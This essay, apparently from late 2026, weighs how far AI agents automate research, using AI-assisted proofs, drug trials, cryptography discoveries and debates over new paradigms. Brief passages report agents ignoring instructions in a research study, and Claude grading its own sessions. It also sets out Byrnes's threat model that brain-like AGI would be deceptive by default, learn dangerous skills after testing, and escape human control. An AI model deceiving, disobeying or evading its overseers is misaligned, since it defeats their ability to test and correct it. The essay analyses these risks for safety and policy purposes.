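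Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that a method recovers between ordinary training on the weak model's answers and training on correct answers. If these would give 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

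The agents designed all the experiments themselves. Nine of them worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22.50 an hour, which is cheap for research. But the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two people, who might have made more progress with more time. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

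Companies are also giving AI looser instructions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, based on a fairly vague request. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and people may have changed which tasks they gave it.

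### Inventing methods and answering open questions

A measurable goal doesn't guarantee new ideas. When Prime Intellect had agents without internet access try to improve a research result, the models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. But none produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions all resembled published ones. Combining known methods can still be valuable, since Anthropic is probably right that most AI progress is incremental.

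In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues studied whole research projects rather than single improvements. They took two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents did all the engineering, including writing and running the code. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

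Five kinds of failure recurred in the logs, including ignoring instructions. The same failures appeared in a second test with a different model and agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Codex, so one badly configured agent is unlikely to have caused them. Still, two projects are too few to estimate how often AI would fail. The reviewers knew the subject extremely well, but they had their own answers in mind and may have been less open to a different approach. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions, without telling the reviewers which were which.

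### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took a detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

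Anthropic chose moments when the person could have done better, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these rates applied to research in general, Claude would win more than half the time only if people chose poorly at more than two-thirds of such moments. The results suggest that Claude could be a useful second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to take its advice. But they cover only the choice of the next step within a project, and Anthropic still considers people better at judging which problems matter.

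### Why execution is ahead and whether judgement is catching up

Execution is probably ahead because developers can more easily train models on work that a computer can check, which is also why AI is better at programming than at business strategy. A research direction may take months to pay off, and the company never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen another. Even experts often disagree about which ideas are promising. Developers therefore have much less to train on.

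Interpreting results falls in between. A computer can check whether a calculation is correct but not whether a surprising result comes from a flaw in the experiment. GPT-6 Astra missed such a flaw when it tried to do Epoch AI's own research and treated empty answers as an important finding.

Some newer models are better at noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Clark, of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents have to work out how an unknown material conducts heat. They can run four more experiments, but the simulator they use may be wrong, for example because it leaves out heat loss through the sides. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting.

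According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

The gap thus seems to be narrowing for designing experiments and diagnosing problems within a project, but there is much less evidence of this for deciding which projects are worth doing. AI companies might still close that second gap without human-like learning, by training models on their records of many experiments and outcomes to predict which ideas will work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models made such predictions better than human experts in some situations. But the companies' records only cover ideas that somebody chose to try, so a model trained on them might be much worse at judging an approach unlike any of those.

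## Mathematics and the sciences as test cases

Mathematics is the clearest example so far of AI producing major results in one field while staying weak at other work. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas for a faster way to find the cheapest set of links connecting every point in a network. The method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The three human authors checked and simplified the work. That month, the same model failed to complete a single task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

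### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which are not evenly divisible by any smaller number except 1. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are about 455 million below 10 billion, and the formula is off by only about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

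On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

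Alpöge contributed a great deal, steering the work for several months. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. When Anthropic simply asked Claude to solve the problem in August, Claude failed, though it found a lesser result. But Anthropic's models improved between August and November, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from Alpöge's guidance.

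Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two programs confirmed that it proves exactly the Mathlib statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

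Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it. Alpöge's outline makes no sense to experts in the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and one of them said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it.

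### Determinants and permanents

The second result concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 3, 4, the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2, and the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows, both combine more than two quintillion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The fastest known methods for the permanent need very roughly a million steps for 20 rows, and the number roughly doubles with each extra row.

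In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. This is equivalent to saying that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains the formulas that can be computed efficiently in this way, and VNP contains all of those as well as the permanent. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of the conjecture.

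Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as n^(c × ∛log n), where c is a constant. An efficient method would have a fixed exponent, such as the 3 in n³, but here the exponent keeps rising, though very slowly. Going from 100 rows to 10¹⁶ rows only doubles it. The true number of steps could lie anywhere between this lower bound and 2ⁿ.

People contributed much less to the claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP than to the Riemann proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. No mathematician had checked the proof when the paper came out. Lean had verified the steps, but only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matched the paper's.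 OpenAI's proof also comes with a Lean version.

### Fourier transforms and multiplication

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for a recording with n samples. The fastest known way to multiply two n-digit numbers also took about n log n steps, compared with about n² for the method taught in schools. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that do both tasks in very slightly fewer steps (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note on the multiplication algorithm that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

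On 24 November, OpenAI went further by proving that, under the standard rules for counting operations, a Fourier transform of n samples needs only about n√(log n) operations, and that no method can use substantially fewer. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. But the formula leaves out constant factors, which could make the new method slower in practice.

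Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. The checking is less uniform than for the Riemann proof. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that the later Fourier result has a machine-checked Lean proof, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out in mid-November that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the October results.

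### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematical research needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward it for the ones that pass. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a million attempts would give 1,000 correct proofs to learn from. An expert who took an hour to check each attempt would need about 500 working years to find them.

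Easy checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it tried. The AI must therefore have failed on more than 3,000. A law firm couldn't use an assistant with that record, because somebody would have to read every contract it drafted to find the good ones.

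AI can also do much of the translation into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Mathematicians had been working together on one since 2024. Developers could use such translations to extend automatic checking to more of the existing mathematical literature.

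The checks have limits even in mathematics. A Lean proof can be valid but not match the written proof that comes with it. Three researchers whose work Torres summarises found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or help anyone understand why it is true.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that these conditions are rare elsewhere. Hundreds of people or more spent years building Mathlib, and biology and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was impressive but led to little outside chess.

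The point about checking is good, but the comparison with Deep Blue goes too far. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models now producing proofs can also write software. Mathematical ability is also useful elsewhere, including for attacking cryptography, where Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that AI had found weaknesses.

### New ideas or new combinations

Someone who thinks these results show general intelligence could argue that new proofs need new ideas, and that a system that can have new ideas in mathematics could probably have them in other fields. Tom Gur of Cambridge University considers the advance on VP and VNP far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report. The multiplication algorithm also beat a limit experts believed in, so AI can't simply have been following their expectations.

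The competing explanation is that AI searches through a huge number of combinations of known methods and uses the checker to find one that works. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof adapts an existing tool to split the problem into two cases. Diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", then solves one of them. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No person could know all of that equally well, so AI's advantage may come from breadth of knowledge. Few experts would have looked for a faster multiplication method if they thought one was impossible.

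I doubt that the two explanations are completely distinct, since mathematicians also build proofs mostly from earlier work. In any case, originality isn't the same as human-like generality. Mathematics is a familiar domain for the models, which were trained on much of the literature, and developers can give them almost unlimited practice in it. A brilliant new idea in number theory from a model would therefore be weak evidence that it could learn to run a restaurant.

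Proving that P differs from NP would be a harder test of originality. P equals NP if a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says that researchers have no good approaches to the problem, and compares using language models on it to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon". If he is right, AI has few existing ideas to recombine, so a proof it found without expert guidance would be strong evidence of new ideas. Failure would be much weaker evidence that AI lacks originality, because people have failed too.

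Fortnow might be wrong about this. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 2022 he thought AI was far from filling in the details of his proofs, and didn't imagine it finding proofs itself. One reader of the later post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, which could be enough to develop the missing methods.

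Mathematicians may get some evidence sooner, as they come to understand the existing proofs. If the Riemann proof turns out to rest on a new concept that helps with other problems, "recombination" would describe it poorly. If it remains a vast assembly of known results, "search" would be a better description.

Researchers could test for generality by inventing a small area of mathematics with its own definitions and no literature. They would give a model and graduate students the same short introduction, without letting the model train on the area or use a proof checker. If the model made as much progress as the students, its ability would have to extend beyond search with a checker. If it did well only when allowed thousands of checked attempts, its ability would more likely be limited to that kind of search.

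### Effects on mathematicians

Young mathematicians already expect AI to affect their careers. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, so the figure might be higher now. But it measures only what people expected, and some of them will stay. Those most worried about AI may also have been the most likely to respond. The survey can't show whether universities need fewer mathematicians, particularly as many of their jobs involve teaching. It suggests that AI could shrink a profession by discouraging people from entering it, even if no employer replaces anyone with AI.

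AI is also changing how mathematicians work. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and people increasingly explain results that AI has found. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption that researchers had used to argue that many problems are hard. Two computer scientists then posted simpler versions of the proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Explaining and simplifying AI's results could keep mathematicians busy for years, but AI may learn to do that too.

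### Drugs and other slow experiments

Some work in laboratory science resembles mathematics. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules about fourfold in just under four weeks. A computer can time a program and compare its output with the original's. But someone has to make and test a newly designed protein to find out whether it attaches to its target. Anthropic is co-sponsoring a competition that includes laboratory tests of over 5,000 designs.

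Testing a drug in people is slower still. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, entered a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. Phase 3 is usually the last large test before approval. Insilico Medicine (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

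Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Even if AI made discovery instant, the total would fall only from twelve years to eight. Testing is then a weak link, and a better model for designing molecules would not shorten it.

But companies can test many drugs at once. If AI found ten times as many candidates as good as today's, and companies had enough patients, doctors and money to test them all, ten times as many drugs would eventually reach the market each year. AI could also choose better candidates. If one in five drugs passed its trials instead of one in ten, the number of new drugs would double without extra trials. Slow trials may therefore delay AI's transformation of medicine by a decade without making it much smaller.

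Slow tests also make it harder to train AI. A model can learn from thousands of proof attempts in a day, but a drug trial gives one main result after several years. Developers could use faster tests on cells or in simulations, but this works only if those tests predict what happens in patients. Otherwise, the model would learn to find drugs that pass the quick tests but fail in people.

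## Whether it matters which paradigm reaches AGI first

If language-model agents can do the key tasks, much of the economy and of AI research could change before any system learns as people do. The first group to build "true" AGI might then have a much less valuable lead than it would if AGI were the finish line of a race, as discussions of AI strategy often assume.

The opposing view is that the last few abilities AI acquires could matter most. An AI that needed people to supervise its learning might automate 90% of office work and still be unable to improve itself unaided or escape human control.

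The choice of paradigm probably matters least for when large changes begin. It matters more for the size of the economic gains, who holds power and which rules governments can enforce, and most for safety.

### How much delay a new paradigm would bring

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI could be close enough to worry about even if language models can never become AGI, contrary to what some people argue. Critics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus mostly think the field took a wrong turn with the transformer and language models. AGI might therefore need an advance as large as the transformer (2017) or, at most, modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

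Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it has already lasted. In a common version, something that has lasted T years has a t/(T+t) chance of ending within the next t years. That gives a 25% chance of ending within the next T/3 years and a 50% chance within the next T years.

| Most recent advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of the next one within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
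|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the first two rows and concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years. That is about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI.

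The answer depends heavily on which row applies, and Alexander gives no evidence that AI paradigms follow the rule. But other simple assumptions give similar results. If advances as large as the transformer come at random, once every 8 to 16 years on average, the chance of one in the next three years is between 17% and 31%.

A bigger problem is that the next paradigm might not be enough for AGI. If it had an even chance of being enough, the 25% would fall to about 12%. The rule also covers only the paradigm's invention, not the time needed to develop it. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, though Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and AI companies now have the chips to scale a new method quickly.

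Alexander also expects companies to switch to other ideas if scaling language models stops working, and progress to continue at about the same rate. This assumes that companies would notice that scaling had stopped working. If language models keep improving at most things but stay bad at a few essential ones, as Byrnes expects, companies may see no reason to switch.

Automated research could shorten the wait further. If people alone would need 20 more years to find the right paradigm, research ten times as fast would find it in two. Byrnes doubts that language models will contribute this much. In 2025 he compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a $1 million prize. Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis, which weakens the comparison. Still, a checker can settle whether a proof is correct, whereas automated researchers could discard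 a new learning algorithm because an early version might do nothing impressive. But if Byrnes is right that such algorithms need little computing power, agents could test thousands of them.

In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years. He and Alexander therefore disagree more about what would happen next than about the date.

### What a more general AI would add to the economy

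Large economic effects don't require AGI, and some of AI's benefits might not appear in growth figures. Conversable Economist points out that people discuss AI's effect on jobs and output far more than its possible health benefits.

But success with language models could make a more general AI more valuable. In the earlier example, where machines take over 90% of tasks and output rises 92-fold, about 92% of income goes to the people doing the remaining 10% of tasks, if workers earn what their work adds to output. A company whose AI could do those tasks would be competing for that 92%.

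This is a reason to think the race to AGI would still matter after key tasks are automated. It may become less urgent for the public, who would already be much richer, but the reward for winning would grow.

### Encryption and the balance of power

A single narrow ability, such as breaking encryption, could be enough to shift the balance of power well before either kind of AI transforms the economy. Encryption protects bank transfers, passwords and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. Both companies said the public was in no immediate danger.

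Governments and investors had already reacted. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the agency cited private disclosures from AI companies, and that eight large technology firms supported the call. Bitcoin fell sharply, while cybersecurity shares rose.

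These unpublished weaknesses affect older cryptography now in use. They are separate from an attack that Anthropic published a few days earlier, which weakens the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has said which standards are affected, or whether the discovery breaks them or only weakens the assumptions behind them.

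Public information is therefore not enough to tell how much power the discovery would give an attacker. The companies also haven't said how much the researchers guided the models. But the discovery was serious enough for both companies to move up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government's deadline for moving its own systems is 2030. If a rival's model found a practical attack on the older encryption at the end of 2027, any federal system that waited for the deadline would be exposed for two to three years. The exposure would be the same whether or not the model had human-like generality.

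### Weak links and the speed of harm

Jones suggests a more general reason why harm might come before most of the benefits. Weak links slow growth, but an attacker may need to break only one to do serious damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Better AI for defenders may not cancel this out. If a payment system has 200 exploitable flaws and the defenders' AI finds 99% of them, two remain. An interest.co.nz commentary adds that attackers can use a new AI immediately, while institutions take time to respond. Slow adoption would therefore delay the defence as well as the economic benefits.

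But attackers have weak links too. Someone who uses AI to design a virus still has to obtain materials, make the virus and avoid getting infected. Jones's argument is strongest for attacks that happen entirely on computers and weaker for ones that need a long series of physical steps.

A Princeton (2026) summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's growth model is more hopeful, suggesting that a delay of about 75 years before explosive growth could give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks. This reasoning applies to dangers that depend on AI taking over most of the economy, but not to those that require only one strong AI capability.

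In slides from February 2026, Jones estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce catastrophic risk. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per capita. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation ignores how well the spending would work, but Jones thinks it would be easy to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. The case for some of this spending doesn't depend on which paradigm leads to AGI.

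### Safety with a brain-like successor

Much of the rest of AI safety does depend on the paradigm, if Byrnes is right. In his account, language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people write, which also gives them fairly human habits. Brain-like AGI would instead learn mainly through reinforcement and planning, finding whatever actions lead to the outcomes it values. Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless and deceptive by default. Human brains work on similar principles and most people aren't ruthless, so he thinks a solution exists, and he studies human social instincts to find it.

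The friendliness of today's agents would then be weak evidence about their successors. Tests would also be less reliable, because a system that keeps learning might fail a dangerous task when tested and learn to do it later. Byrnes also doubts that developers could rely on brain-like AI to solve its own safety problems. He expects that by the time it could help with safety research, it would find inventing superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) much easier.

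There might be little time to develop new methods. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He cites an estimate from *AI 2027* that the equivalent step with language models would take millions of person-years.

These guesses depend on the brain's learning algorithm being fairly simple. Byrnes points out that our genome is small and that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. That is a reasonable argument that a compact algorithm exists, but such an algorithm could still take years to tune. Byrnes replies that a slow transition requires some bottleneck that allows impressive results yet holds back superintelligence for a long time, and he can't see what it would be.

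If language models discovered the new paradigm, that would support the inference about timing but not the one about safety, because the successor would still be a different kind of system. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care who or what discovered the paradigm.

### Computing power and pauses

Training a leading language model takes a huge data centre, so governments can find the few companies able to do it. Byrnes thinks training brain-like AGI would take less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, could do that in about two months. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train one once the method is known.

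One commenter objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte per connection, storing them would fill the memory of about 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes says the brain almost certainly has less memory capacity than 1,000 such chips, and guesses that it has no more than one. The difference matters for enforcement because a regulator might be able to track sales of 1,000 advanced chips, but has little hope of tracking every purchase of ten.

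Byrnes applies the same reasoning to pauses. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes thought that a pause on unusually large training runs would probably help if transformative AI was going to resemble language models. If it was going to be very different, a pause would probably be counterproductive, because the main obstacle would be finding better algorithms, and researchers who couldn't train larger models would spend more time looking for those algorithms.

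Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. A pause might also slow the search for new algorithms, and so delay both paradigms, if better language models would have done much of the searching.

Byrnes would rather persuade researchers not to publish ideas that bring transformative AI closer, and their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He expects this to gain only a little time. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how secrecy and restricted access help against some dangers, while wide access and transparency help against others, such as a few people gaining too much power. Keeping algorithms secret could therefore make that concentration of power worse.

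### Hybrids and gradual transitions

Many who replied to Byrnes expected a less abrupt change than he did. One thought AGI would probably be a language model with extra components rather than an entirely new system. Another expected memory and continual learning to work badly at first and improve gradually. A third hoped that seeing AI learn slowly would alert people to the danger before AI learned well. If they are right, safety methods would need repeated changes, but developers could test each change on a system similar to the last.

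Another commenter gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. The commenter gave a 10% chance of a less extreme jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI could fully automate AI research. The commenter also took the huge investment in AI as evidence for a gradual transition, but only by a factor of about two, which would lower someone's estimate of a sudden transition from 50% to 33%.

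Byrnes could reply that this investment is in language models and is weak evidence about a paradigm that hardly anyone funds yet. But it is better evidence about hybrids, which would use the same data centres and engineers as language models and serve the same customers. How well today's safety methods carry over may therefore depend more on how much of a system's behaviour still comes from imitating people than on whether the system counts as a new paradigm.

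### Four cases and the decisions they change

In the table below, "soon" means within about five years and "late" means after 20 years or more.

| Case | What would probably happen | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Key tasks suffice, and a more general paradigm follows soon | A different kind of AI arrives while society is still adjusting to the first | Prepare safety methods for both, and decide in advance who may train the successor and how they must test it |
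| Key tasks suffice, and a more general paradigm follows late | Language-model agents cause the transformation | Concentrate on the safety of language models, controls on large data centres, and support for people who lose income |
| Key tasks don't suffice, and a more general paradigm follows soon | Growth and employment look fairly normal until shortly before a rapid change | Prepare for brain-like AI before it looks useful, and don't wait for economic warning signs |
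| Key tasks don't suffice, and a more general paradigm follows late | AI changes some industries, and narrow abilities still cause serious harm | Protect against specific kinds of misuse, and use the extra time for basic safety research |

Some decisions are the same in every row. Replacing weak encryption is worthwhile whether or not AGI is close. So is some research on brain-like AI, because even a 25-year wait isn't long for a problem that may take decades to solve.

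The case for controlling computing power changes most. It is strongest in the second row, where dangerous systems need large data centres. In the third row, controls might miss the most dangerous projects. Jones raises the idea, in slides, of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The tax could still raise money in the third row, as long as companies kept buying chips for language models, but it would do little to slow a small group.

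Pausing large training runs is a harder decision. Suppose a one-year pause delays AGI by nine months if language models lead to it, but brings it forward by three months if a brain-like algorithm does. The pause then delays AGI on average if the chance that language models lead to it is above 25%. If losing a month of preparation for brain-like AI does three times as much harm as gaining a month for language-model AGI does good, the pause is beneficial on average only if that chance is above 50%.
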